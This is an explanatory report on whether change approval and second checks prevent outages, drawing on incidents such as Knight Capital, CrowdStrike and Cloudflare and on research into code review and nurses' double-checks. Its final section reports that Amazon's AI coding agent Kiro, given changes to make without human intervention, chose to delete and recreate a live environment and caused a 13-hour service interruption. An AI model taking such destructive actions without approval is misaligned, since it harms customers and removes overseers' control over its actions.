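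Facebook's case is impossible to judge because, as Communications of the ACM noted, the command, the audit tool and the tool's bug all remain unspecified. If an engineer typed a command that named every router in the backbone, a second reader might well have stopped it. If software generated the command after someone had approved a maintenance job, there may have been no command for a reviewer to read.

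### Why extra care has a ceiling

An approver can catch a fault only if there is some sign of it in the material they look at, and only if they recognise that sign:

**Chance of catching a fault = v × a**

Here v is the chance that the material the approver reviews contains a sign of the fault, and a is the chance that the approver recognises it. A more careful approver raises a but not v. Suppose v is 40% and a is 50%, so the approver catches 20% of faults. Raising a to 90% through training and extra time would increase that share to 36%. Keeping a at 50% and doubling v to 80% would increase it to 40%.

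In four of the ten cases, the change itself contained a sign of the fault: the S3 input, the Rogers filter, the 2019 pattern and the blank value of 2026. The usual value of v is probably higher than 40%, because all ten changes got past whatever checks the operators had. Reviewers catch many ordinary mistakes that never become outages.

The limit on what reviewers can catch still matters for changes that spread quickly. In the earlier online shop example, reviewers had to catch about 98% of faulty changes to make a one-minute release as safe as a day-long one. If even 3% of faulty changes show no sign of the fault in what reviewers see, reviewers cannot catch 98%, however careful they are.

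#### What approvers did not see

As in the maintenance failures, approvers usually see a description of the change but not the state of the system, including any latent faults elsewhere.

Adding a second check helps less if both checks rely on the same assumption. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1%, but if they always miss the same faults, they will together miss 10%. CrowdStrike's validator and its rule-writing program both relied on the definition with 21 fields, and a human reader using that program would have relied on the same definition. CrowdStrike later planned a validator check, due by 19 August 2024, that compares the number of fields a rule uses with the number of values the sensor actually supplies. This is a better second check because the second number comes from the sensor rather than the definition.

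Earlier successes also made people less careful at CrowdStrike, Rogers and Cloudflare. In each case the new change belonged to a familiar type but did something for the first time. A search of CrowdStrike's earlier rules would have shown that all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field. A program could run such searches and add a note like "first rule to use field 21" to the approval request. The approver could then see that the field was untested without knowing about the missing value. Almost every change is new in some way, though, so the program should track only a few features, such as fields, types of action and commands.

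### Earlier chances to find the fault

In several cases, the approver with the best chance of preventing the accident reviewed a change that came before the final one. The SEC noted that Knight could have discovered the disabled share counter by retesting Power Peg in 2005, when its programmers moved the counter. A reviewer at that point was looking at the change that disabled the counter.

CrowdStrike's best chance to catch the mismatch came before it released sensor 7.11 in February 2024, when a reviewer could have compared the 21 fields in the template's definition with the 20 values in the code. A program can easily make this comparison, which is tedious for a person. CrowdStrike automated it after the outage and confirmed that no other template had the same mismatch.

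Cloudflare thinks a set of engineering rules would have prevented its outages of November and December 2025. These rules also apply earlier, when engineers write the software. One requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state.

Cloudflare wrote the rules after the outages, so naturally they fit these two cases. The company's argument is still convincing, because a reviewer can insist that a program handle a bad file without guessing what will make the file bad, which is much easier than tracing a permission change through a database query to a crash. This requirement doesn't help with old code unless someone goes back over it, and the December bug had been there for years.

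### Three ways approval fails

"Approval failed" can mean that nobody approved the change, that someone approved it without the information they needed, or that someone approved a sound plan but people or software didn't follow it. Each problem needs a different remedy.

#### Nobody approved the change

No second person at Knight checked that the code had been copied correctly, so a required check would have added a missing safeguard. The same may be true of CrowdStrike's file, if nobody besides its author reviewed it individually. An operator can fix this by setting the deployment tool to block any release that a second person hasn't approved.

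A program can sometimes give the approval instead of a person. It can compare eight servers faster than a technician can, and it will not skip one out of tiredness or haste. If people had to approve each of Cloudflare's 288 daily feature files, someone would have to make a decision every five minutes around the clock. An automated test and a staged release are better suited to that job.

#### The approval was uninformed

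Cloudflare reviewed its changes in 2019 and 2026, but the tests did not give the reviewers the information they needed. At Rogers, the low risk rating misled anyone who relied on it. A second approver would add little in such cases, because they would read the same material as the first. The operator should instead provide better evidence, such as results from a realistic test, or choose a reviewer with the right knowledge. Xona recommended that engineering, operations and project management all take part in auditing network configuration changes.

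Approvers also need to know what they are approving. Knight's written procedures required a senior member of the relevant business unit to approve each review of its market controls. The SEC found that Knight's staff disagreed about whether some of the procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only confirm that they existed. Some approvers may therefore have signed only to confirm that controls existed, while a reader would have taken their signatures to mean that the controls were adequate.

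#### The work differed from the plan

At Amazon, the playbook called for removing a few servers, but the engineer accidentally removed many more. Knight meant to put the new code on all eight servers, but the technician put it on only seven. Facebook's command may also have done something other than what was planned, since Facebook wrote that it was meant to assess capacity.

Studying the plan more closely would not have helped, because the mistakes were made in carrying it out. The operator has to check the work against the plan. A tool can list exactly which servers a command will remove before it runs, and refuse to exceed the approved number. After a deployment, another tool can confirm that every server has the intended version. AWS's minimum-capacity limit is less strict, because it would allow a mistyped command that removed more servers than planned but left enough running. However,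 it would also block an approved plan that would leave too few.

Knight had two of these problems. The technician departed from the plan, and no second person was there to notice. The FAA's outage may have involved none of the three. If competent people approved the installation with all the information anyone had, and the contractor carried it out as planned, better approval would not have prevented the outage.

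### Showing the approver what could go wrong

Some approvers might still have decided differently if they had known how far the change would reach and how bad the worst outcome could be. Even without finding the fault, they could have compared the possible damage with the benefit and asked for a safer way to make the change.

Cloudflare's change of December 2025 is the clearest example. Suppose the engineers had seen this notice: "Benefit: turns off an internal tool. Reach: every server, within about a minute. Worst outcome: customers' websites stop working." Even someone who knows nothing about "execute" rules would see that the benefit is small compared with the risk, and would naturally want to try the change on a few servers first.

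A similar notice could have helped at CrowdStrike. An approver who was told that the file would go to millions of computers at once, and could stop them from starting, would have had good reason to ask for a test on one of them. At Facebook, anyone who thought they were approving a measurement might have reconsidered if told that the command could disconnect every data centre. *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) repeats a Reuters figure of 3.5 billion affected users.

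Rogers has already adopted something like this. Xona found that the company's new risk method would have rated the deletion as high risk and required a stricter audit and approval from more senior technical staff. That is encouraging, but Xona also called the method complex and thought it would have to be used before anyone could tell how good it was. It is also easy to rate a change correctly after it has caused an outage.

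A notice is only as reliable as its estimate of the change's reach. Facebook's audit tool was supposed to recognise dangerous commands, but it failed. An honest estimate for Cloudflare's permission change would probably have been one database, updated gradually, because nobody had realised that changing that database could crash every server. For changes like these, the operator could list the worst thing that has ever happened to the affected system, or state that the full reach is unknown.

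Warnings also become less effective when they are frequent. Suppose 40 of the shop's 200 daily changes go to every server, and one in a thousand of those is faulty. In 25 days the approver will see 1,000 serious warnings, of which on average only one will be for a faulty change. Refusing all 1,000 changes would halt the shop's work, and studying each closely would take more time than most approvers have. But an approver who can respond to any warning by sending the change to 100 servers first doesn't have to guess which change is faulty.

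## Does approval reduce failures in general?

Famous outages can show how approval fails but not how often, because when a reviewer catches a fault, the author fixes it and hardly anyone outside the team hears about it.

Suppose the online shop's engineers write 1,000 faulty changes over the years, and one in a hundred of those they release causes an outage that makes the news. If reviewers stop 900 of the faulty changes, there is one such outage instead of the ten there would be without review. But in either case, somebody who studied only the news reports would find that a reviewer had approved every change behind an outage, and might conclude that review was useless.

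Comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes within one company can also mislead. Operators tend to review their riskiest changes most closely, so reviewed changes might fail more often even if review made each of them safer.

To test approval fairly, an operator would choose at random which changes get a review, treat all changes alike otherwise, and count the failures in each group. The test needs many changes because failures are rare. If one unreviewed change in a thousand fails and review halves that rate, the operator would need about 94,000 changes to have an 80% chance of a statistically clear result. At 200 changes a day, the test would take 15 months, and half of the changes would go out unreviewed. Outages like CrowdStrike's are so rare that no single company could measure the effect of approval on them this way. The software research below relies instead on surveys, review records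 and small experiments, while medicine has a few randomised trials.

### Outages that begin with a change

In Google's postmortem analysis, two-thirds of outages began with new software or configuration, and 9% were due to shifts in users' behaviour, which no approver controls. Even if Google's approvers had caught every faulty change, about a third of the outages would still have happened.

The two-thirds figure doesn't measure how well approval worked, though. Google requires a review of every change to its main body of code, so approved changes probably triggered many of these outages. But the figure is consistent with reviewers stopping none of the faulty changes, or with their stopping half, in which case Google would have had about twice as many outages of this kind without review.

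Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that failed changes were the most common cause of the incidents financial firms reported to it, according to findings quoted by Kosli, a software vendor. Most firms nevertheless rated their own change management as mature.

### Formal approval boards

The best-known evidence on formal approval comes from DORA, a Google research group that surveys people who build and run software. For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, DORA asked almost 1,000 of them to estimate how often their organisation released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how long repairs took, and what percentage of changes harmed the service and needed fixing. DORA sorted the answers into four performance groups. The lowest group typically released changes between once a month and once every six months, and reported that 46–60% of them failed. The other three groups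 reported 0–15%.

DORA found no evidence that organisations had fewer failed changes when they required a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. Staff at these organisations were also 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group for software delivery performance.

One sentence in the report seems to contradict this by describing formal approval as negatively correlated with failure rates, which would mean fewer failures with approval. It is probably a slip. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, from the same research programme, found no correlation, according to a passage quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*.

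The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence than it looks. DORA's groups are based on speed as well as reliability, so the figure partly reflects the time spent waiting for a board. Respondents estimated their own failure rates, and some may not have known the true number. Failures could also be causing the approvals, since DORA notes that organisations often add them after a run of bad releases. And the failure rate counts a brief slowdown and a worldwide outage equally, so a board that prevented one catastrophe in ten years would barely change it.

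DORA attributes the result to extra approvals slowing releases down, so that more changes pile up in each one, and the data supported this. At the shop, with 200 changes a day and one in a thousand faulty, a daily release has an 18% chance of containing a fault. If a board met weekly and the shop released 1,400 changes together, the chance would be 75%, even though each change would be no more likely to be faulty. The engineers would also have seven times as many changes to search for the cause. According to a quotation in sysdesign-wiki, the FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates, and this arithmetic may explain part of the difference.

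Kosli also quotes the FCA as finding that advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the boards were rubber-stamping changes. If 5% of changes are faulty, a board that rejects 8% could be stopping all the faulty ones. Teams may also prepare more carefully when they expect questions. Judging the boards would require knowing how many of the rejected changes were faulty.

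DORA recommends replacing outside approval with review by teammates, supported by automated tests and monitoring. Its survey evidence for teammate review is thinner than its evidence against outside approval. People who clearly understood their organisation's approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, but that measures how well they knew the steps, not how many faults their teammates caught. DORA's guide for practitioners, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 survey. It adds the sensible point that approval board members far removed from a change may not understand what it will do.

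### What code reviewers find

Code review tools record what reviewers write, so researchers can study the comments colleagues make on each other's code. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed developers at Microsoft, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the main reason for review for 44% of each group surveyed, but only 78 of the comments, or 14%, concerned defects. Most of those pointed out simple errors in logic. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code were twice as common as comments about defects.

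Other research has found similar results. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites classic studies in which about 75% of review comments concerned how easy the code would be to read and maintain. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) puts the share about security at roughly 1%, in line with the five comments out of 570 at Microsoft. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents should replace human inspectors, cites a study by Czerwonka and colleagues for the conclusion that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors in logic.

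None of these percentages measures how many defects reviewers catch. If a reviewer makes six comments about naming and one about a defect, 14% of the comments concern defects, whether the change contained one defect or ten.

Google once asked engineers about a change that colleagues had recently reviewed, and two of the 44 who replied said the comments had found a bug. Google's engineers were making about 20,000 reviewed changes on an average workday at the time, so at the survey's rate, reviewers would have found bugs in about 900 changes a day. Two answers are far too few to support that number, but even a tenth of it would mean that review kept many bugs from reaching users.

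Reviewers find more defects when they know the code. In the Microsoft survey, programmers rated finding defects as the task that needed the most understanding of a change, and 82% said reviewers familiar with the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more likely to expose subtle faults. This supports the earlier judgement that Rogers needed a routing specialist more than another approval.

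Many approvals leave no sign of scrutiny. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* cites studies in which 64.7% of proposed changes drew no comments. Some reviewers presumably read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, so 64.7% is an upper limit on the share of changes approved without careful reading or comment.

#### Larger changes

Reviewers pay less attention to each file as a change grows. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 proposed changes from 182 open-source projects. Each extra file in a change cut the odds that a reviewer would comment on any given file by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds for a file in a 12-file change are 60% lower than in a two-file change. The paper also describes an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which 106 people reviewed code with planted bugs and were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the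 last.

The effect on later bugs is smaller and less consistent. Rahman and colleagues found that 56.7% of files listed first later appeared in a bug-fixing change, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. Later fixes were least common for changes of around ten files and more common for very small changes, perhaps because these gave reviewers too little context. Files that reviewers commented on were no less likely to need a fix later. But the measure is crude, since it counts more than half of all files as buggy, and reviewers may comment most on the files that are hardest to get right.

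#### Does more review mean fewer defects?

According to *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* (2019), McIntosh and colleagues found that low review coverage and participation were associated with poorer software. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on the original data from Qt, a software toolkit, and on new data from Google's Chrome browser, but could not confirm the link. Statistical models without review measures explained the number of defects after release at least as well as models with them. A component's size, its past defects and who had written it mattered more.

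This finding weakens the claim that more thorough review produces better software, but it does not show that review is useless. Chrome's developers must have every change reviewed, so Krutauz and colleagues were mostly comparing more review with less, and could not see what Chrome would be like without any.

In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 85% of the research software engineers who responded agreed that review reduces bugs. Their opinion is some evidence, because they see the faults that reviewers catch, but they can't tell how many get through.

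### Double-checking drugs in hospitals

Hospitals have tested the second check more directly. Many require two nurses to check a drug, at least if it is dangerous, before a patient receives it. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. They rated only three as good. Of those, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 examined harm to patients.

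Some of the trials in the review suggest a benefit. In a 1992 trial on the wards of an Australian geriatric unit, the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, so it probably missed many errors. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, researchers planted a wrong dose. Of the pairs whose drug required a double-check, 33% caught the error, compared with 9% of the others. But the two groups handled different drugs, and with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

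The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) agreed that good studies were scarce, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues for keeping such checks and using them judiciously.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) describes observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses carried out some form of full check for 93.5% of those. But the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which researchers call a primed check.

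These required checks had no statistically significant effect on errors. The best estimate was an 11% reduction in the odds of an error, but the data were consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether independent checking works.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416. A nurse who asks for a second opinion because something looks doubtful probably gets a more attentive answer than one who needs a signature. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with.

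### Why the second check is seldom independent

In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose alone before the two compare answers. In a primed check, the first nurse might hold up a syringe and say, "Five milligrams, yes?" If she has misread the prescription, her colleague hears the wrong dose before seeing the correct one and is more likely to accept the mistake.

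The pressure to work this way is strong. In the children's wards described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, two nurses had to sign for each drug, and nurses had come to use primed checks to get both signatures. One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Rogers's risk rating fell on much the same reasoning. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague also hindered double-checking. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior one.

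Even when people carry out a check, they may skip most of its steps. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check.

Code review primes reviewers because they normally read the author's explanation and solution before thinking about the problem, and they rarely work out a separate answer to compare. The author's tests can repeat the author's misunderstanding.

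A second check can also make the first person less careful. Suppose a pharmacist working alone misses 10% of the errors in prescriptions. When a colleague checks her work, she relaxes and misses 20%, and the colleague catches half of those. The colleague catches many real errors, but 10% still reach patients, as before.

For this reason, counting the errors that checkers catch can exaggerate the benefit of checking. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) mentions studies in community pharmacies where double checks found errors in 2.6–4.2% of cases, about half of them potentially significant. These catches are worthwhile, but the first person might not have made some of the errors if they had expected no second check.

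### Which kinds of review have support

In software, the best-supported form of approval is review by a colleague who knows the system, especially when the change is small enough to read properly. These reviewers clearly find faults, but no one has measured well how many failures they prevent. Independent checks of a specific fact, such as a dose or the version of the software on each server, have a little support from trials, though the case for them rests more on common sense.

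There is no good evidence that sign-off by a board outside the team reduces failures, and the delay encourages larger releases. The surveys are too weak to rule out that a board occasionally prevents a disaster. DORA recommends keeping the boards but having them coordinate teams and settle questions of business risk, which seems a better use of people who don't know the code.

A routine second signature is the hardest kind of approval to justify, because it takes time and may make the first person less careful. In the children's hospital, each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, so the required ones took about 355 hours. If an independent check took three times as long, the same hours would be enough for about 1,100 doses instead of 3,300. The hospital could reserve these checks for its most dangerous drugs, which fits Zhao and colleagues' recommendation to focus the requirement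 on higher-risk situations. A software operator could likewise reserve independent checks for changes that reach every machine at once.

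## Were these failures human error or system design?

Operators often respond to an outage by requiring another check, and whether that makes sense depends on how they explain the outage. Amazon's S3 failure has two accurate explanations. An engineer entered the wrong input, and an investigator who stopped there might recommend that a colleague read the next command before it runs. The system also let one typing mistake disable storage for a whole region, and an investigator who asked why might recommend limiting what the command can do.

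### Active failures and latent conditions

In *Human error*, an article for doctors, James Reason (2000) distinguished a person approach to accidents from a system approach. People who take the person approach blame carelessness, forgetfulness or poor motivation, and respond with retraining, discipline or another written procedure. People who take the system approach expect mistakes even in the best organisations, so they ask why the defences failed.

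The psychologist James Reason became interested in mistakes in the early 1970s, after he spooned cat food into his teapot. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) describes how he was making tea while his cat howled to be fed. He noticed that the mistake wasn't random, because he was doing two similar jobs at once. Doing them one at a time would have prevented it more reliably than resolving to concentrate.

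Reason used the term "active failures" for mistakes by people in direct contact with a system, which usually do harm at once. "Latent conditions" are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers build in, perhaps years before anything goes wrong. They include latent software faults, too few staff, alarms that nobody trusts and unworkable procedures. Reason originally called them latent "errors" but changed the word on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake.

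The safety researcher Sidney Dekker similarly distinguishes an old view of human error from a new one. In the old view, a basically sound system fails because of a few unreliable people. In the new view, a mistake is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system, so an investigation should begin with the mistake and not end there. The physician Richard Cook goes further in *How Complex Systems Fail*, rejecting the idea of a single "root cause". He argues that a catastrophe needs several small failures, none of which would be enough alone.

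Knight's accident fits this description well:

| What happened | When | Type | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight left Power Peg on its servers | 2003 | Latent | Delete unused code |
| Programmers moved the share counter without retesting Power Peg | 2005 | Latent | Retest after each change |
| Programmers reused the old flag | 2012 | Latent | Create a new flag |
| A technician missed the eighth server | July 2012 | Active | Have a second technician compare the servers |
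| Knight had no automatic limit for the whole firm | Until the accident | Latent | Block orders above a limit |
| Staff removed the new code from seven servers | 1 August 2012 | Active | Disconnect the router before looking for the fault |

The accident would not have happened without the technician's omission, but it also required the leftover code, the moved counter and the reused flag. An automatic limit would have kept the loss small despite all four. Attributing the accident to human error singles out the technician's omission, the only one of the four causes for which the repair is a check by a second person.

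### What hindsight can and cannot explain

AWS acknowledged the engineer's mistake in its account of the S3 outage, but the repairs it described were all to its systems, such as adding a minimum capacity limit to the removal tool. It did not announce that a second person would have to approve commands like the engineer's.

The SEC wanted both kinds of repair at Knight, but it wrote only that a double-check "could have" averted the events.

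John Allspaw's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) objected to engineers treating the order as a postmortem. Allspaw, who works in web operations, thought a postmortem should explain how an event happened and then help prevent or handle similar ones. In his view, listing what Knight failed to do doesn't explain why the technician believed the job was finished or why staff thought a rollback would help. People do what makes sense to them given their goals and what they can see, which safety researchers call local rationality.

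Allspaw would have asked what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code, and whether staff had received the "Power Peg disabled" emails before. The right fix depends on the answers. If a deployment tool wrongly reported success on every server, a second technician looking at the same screen would have been misled too. If the technician was working from an old list of seven servers, Knight needed a current one. The SEC did not record what the technician believed about the eighth server, although it did record what the chief executive believed when he signed his certificate.

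Allspaw also warned against judging a decision by its result. He asked whether Knight's precautions would have seemed as imprudent if the firm had lost only $1,000. The SEC found that Knight's controls were not "reasonably designed", but he suspected people use such phrases only after an accident and would have called the same controls adequate the day before.

This criticism is stronger for the double-check, which the market access rule did not mention, than for the automatic limit. A reader named JC pointed out under the essay that the SEC had required automatic limits since 2011. Allspaw replied that the rule left firms to decide what limit was "appropriate". That is true, but Knight had no automatic firm-wide limit of any size, so the rule's vagueness is a poor excuse.

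A blog post, *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (2013), made a similar objection about checks inside the order router. It argued that code that receives its input only from other code in the same system doesn't normally repeat the other code's checks, just as a website doesn't require a password again at every step. This is a fair description of ordinary programming, but the router was the last part of Knight's system that could stop an order from reaching the market, and it turned each customer's order into new orders that hadn't gone through the earlier checks.

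"What if" questions are a poor way to explain people's behaviour, but nobody can choose a repair without them. An engineer who adds a limit after an accident does so because she thinks it would have changed the outcome and will change the next one. Hochstein's *The problem with counterfactuals* (2019) goes too far when it rejects "what if" reasoning more completely, on the grounds that it is useful only to someone with a time machine.

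Reconstructing what people were thinking also has limits. In *Pure Reason*, Dekker recalls Reason telling him that he was trying to "crawl into the skull of a dead man". Knight's staff could still answer questions, but memory changes once people know how an event ended. Cook added, in a comment under Allspaw's essay, that no postmortem can be fully objective. Reports on aircraft accidents never mention gravity, for example, because investigators tend to list only the causes they think someone can change.

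### What the statistics count as human error

ITdaily's *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages* draws on a report by the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres. The article says people played a direct or indirect role in 66–80% of serious incidents. Many of those incidents also had other causes, so the figure does not support the headline.

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) generally treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause. In its survey, 92% of 220 respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages of the past three years, but only about three in ten called it a major contributor.

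The category is also very broad. When the survey asked how human error had contributed, the possible answers included too few staff, incorrect procedures and flaws in the data centre's design. Reason would call all of these latent conditions. The 92% therefore partly reflects decisions by managers and designers, which closer supervision of technicians would not correct.

Of 199 respondents, 59% chose the most common answer, that staff had not followed procedures. APMdigest's *Data center outages becoming less frequent* had reported a ten-point rise in this share the year before. Judging whether this supports stricter supervision requires a comparison with work that went well. Allspaw quotes Dekker's argument that people depart from procedures about as often when nothing goes wrong. If technicians skip an outdated step in 60% of all jobs, and skipping it does no harm, they will still have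 skipped it before about 60% of outages.

In a separate Uptime survey, 87% of 98 operators said better management, processes or configuration would have prevented their latest serious outage. Their opinion deserves some weight because they know their own systems, though hindsight probably makes outages look more avoidable than they were. Because the answer covers such different repairs, it is not evidence that approval works better than limits.

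*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that an investigator's starting assumptions also affect the classification. Donnellan and colleagues list Amazon's DynamoDB failure of October 2025 as a networking or configuration error. No human change triggered it, but people had written the programs involved, so an investigator who went back far enough could call it human error. By that standard, almost every software failure would count as human error, and the percentage would not help anyone decide what to repair.

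### Who answers for the system?

Treating every mistake as a symptom of the system can make it seem that nobody is responsible. People in medicine argued about this after hospitals adopted Reason's ideas. *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (Wachter and Pronovost, 2009) addressed doctors who break safety rules, and Wachter wrote in *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (2009) that finding the right balance would save lives. Reason also had doubts. In the title of a 1999 chapter, listed in the references of *Just Culture*, he asked whether investigators were casting the net "too widely".

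Reason's solution was a "just culture", in which staff share an understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. He cited a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. If so, an employer that punished every lapse would be punishing blameless staff about nine times out of ten. It would also discourage staff from reporting mistakes and near misses, which are its best source of information about weaknesses.

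Blame-free postmortems let engineers explain what they did without being punished for it. The main argument for them is that engineers who fear punishment may withhold information no one else has. Knight's technician may have been the only person who knew why he thought the deployment was complete. If he expected to lose his job for explaining, he had good reason to say nothing. Allspaw wondered whether the firm had supported the technician or fired him.

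The people who chose the system can be held responsible even if the technician is protected from blame. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason thought that people higher in an organisation had more potential to create latent weaknesses. At Knight, people with authority left the old code in place for nine years and ran the router without an automatic limit. They had far more time to think about these risks than a technician copying files.

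The SEC's rule required the chief executive to certify the firm's controls each year. This answers much of the objection, because it made a senior person responsible for the system before any failure. Knight's chief executive signed the certification in March 2012 even though he knew that staff were still revising the written description of the controls.

The penalty was less personal than the certificate, because the SEC brought the case only against the firm, which it censured and fined. Knight had since merged with Getco, so some of the owners who bore the cost had no part in the accident. The SEC also called the violations "willful", which in securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

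An operator could apply the same idea more directly to changes by requiring a named executive to approve the maximum number of machines a change may reach before its effects are checked. An executive who allowed changes to reach every machine before that check would have to defend the decision after a worldwide outage, while the engineer who released the faulty change would have to explain only the change.

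### How liability affects postmortems

Legal risk gives companies a reason to disclose less. Delta argues that CrowdStrike should have tested its file on at least one computer, and could quote CrowdStrike in court if the company wrote the same thing. CrowdStrike can more safely write that it now tests every new rule. Readers then learn about the repair but not why the company had thought the old arrangement was good enough, which is what Allspaw wanted to know. It is hard to tell how often lawyers change a postmortem, because companies don't publish earlier drafts.

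Some companies limit who can read their explanations or publish none. Hochstein found that Microsoft's full report on its November 2026 outage seemed to be available only to customers, although a Microsoft executive posted a shortened version. He could not find any public report from Workday about the failure the next day.

Reason noted that blaming an individual suits managers because it separates the mistake from the institution, and that in Britain it was also "legally more convenient". A supplier has a similar interest in blaming the user. Amazon used the phrase "user error" about an outage involving its AI coding tool, Kiro. But blaming the system can be just as convenient if the explanation is vague. A company that blames "a rare combination of conditions" has not identified any decision that someone could have made differently. CrowdStrike's technical report is more useful, even though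 the company faced lawsuits, because it identifies the missing value, the tests that missed it and the fix for each.

### Choosing between another check and a limit

Reason divided error management into making dangerous mistakes less common, which lowers *p* in the earlier formula, and containing the damage from those that still happen, which lowers *H*. People tend to ask for more approval when they blame human error, and for limits on how far a change can spread and faster ways to reverse it when they blame the design.

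Suppose the online shop's engineers type 10,000 commands a year to remove servers, and one in a thousand contains a mistake that would remove 500 servers. The shop could have a colleague check each command, which would catch 80% of the mistakes, or it could limit the tool to removing 20 servers at a time.

| Precaution | Harmful commands a year | Servers lost per command | Servers lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
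| None | 10 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Second reader | 2 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Limit of 20 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Both | 2 | 20 | 40 |

With these invented figures, the limit prevents more harm than the reader does, and nobody has to read 10,000 commands. The reader still prevents four-fifths of the remaining harm, so the two explanations are compatible. The limit also depends on someone noticing the first 20 failures before the engineer runs the command again.

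Cook warns that repairs made after an accident usually add complexity, and with it new ways to fail. His warning applies to limits as well as approvals. Facebook's audit tool had a bug, and the preset limits at Optus and Cloudflare caused outages when data exceeded them. Operators therefore have to test both whether a limit works and what their systems do when they reach it.

Cook also notes that an identical accident is unlikely, because the weaknesses in a system keep changing. The SEC made a related criticism of Knight, which responded to a loss in 2011 only with changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". Requiring a second technician to compare the servers would be another such change, whereas a cap on trading is not specific to one cause.

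A second person's approval can be most useful when someone wants to override a limit. In October 2025, Microsoft's engineers bypassed a protection system that had correctly blocked bad data, and the data then spread. Operators sometimes need to override a limit in an emergency, but they can require a second person to approve each override. Because overrides should be rare, that person has time to ask why the system blocked the change.

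## What part did AI tools play in Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026?

Journalists and some Amazon employees have blamed AI tools for an outage at AWS in December 2025 and for trouble at Amazon's online shop in March 2026. Amazon disputes most of this. It does not appear to have published a full postmortem of any of these outages, so the evidence is mainly leaked documents, accounts from unnamed employees and Amazon's two replies to the press.

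### Kiro and the deleted environment

Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, can carry out changes as well as suggest them. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro change a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the technology news site GeekWire, the Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and said the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours.

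An environment is the set of servers, software and settings that a service runs on. Engineers often delete and rebuild a test environment to clear a fault, since no customers are using it. If they delete a live environment, customers lose the service until it is rebuilt.

The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one region in mainland China. Amazon called the interruption brief and extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and no customer had enquired about it. Customers' own servers and data kept working, so the outage was small compared with the older cases.

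Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program uses to work on a system. Amazon argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. This is true of the permissions, but Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. Both explanations can be true, because the role allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro chose to do so. An engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but one who knew that customers were using the system would probably have looked for another repair first.

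A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention. If so, nobody approved the deletion itself, and the engineers had in effect given standing approval for anything Kiro did within its permissions. That is much broader than the standing approvals described earlier, which cover familiar changes that follow a set procedure.

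The newspaper also reported that AI tools had disrupted AWS at least twice. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The newspaper and Amazon therefore agree that the event happened but disagree about which part of the company it affected. The public accounts do not establish what part an AI tool played in it.

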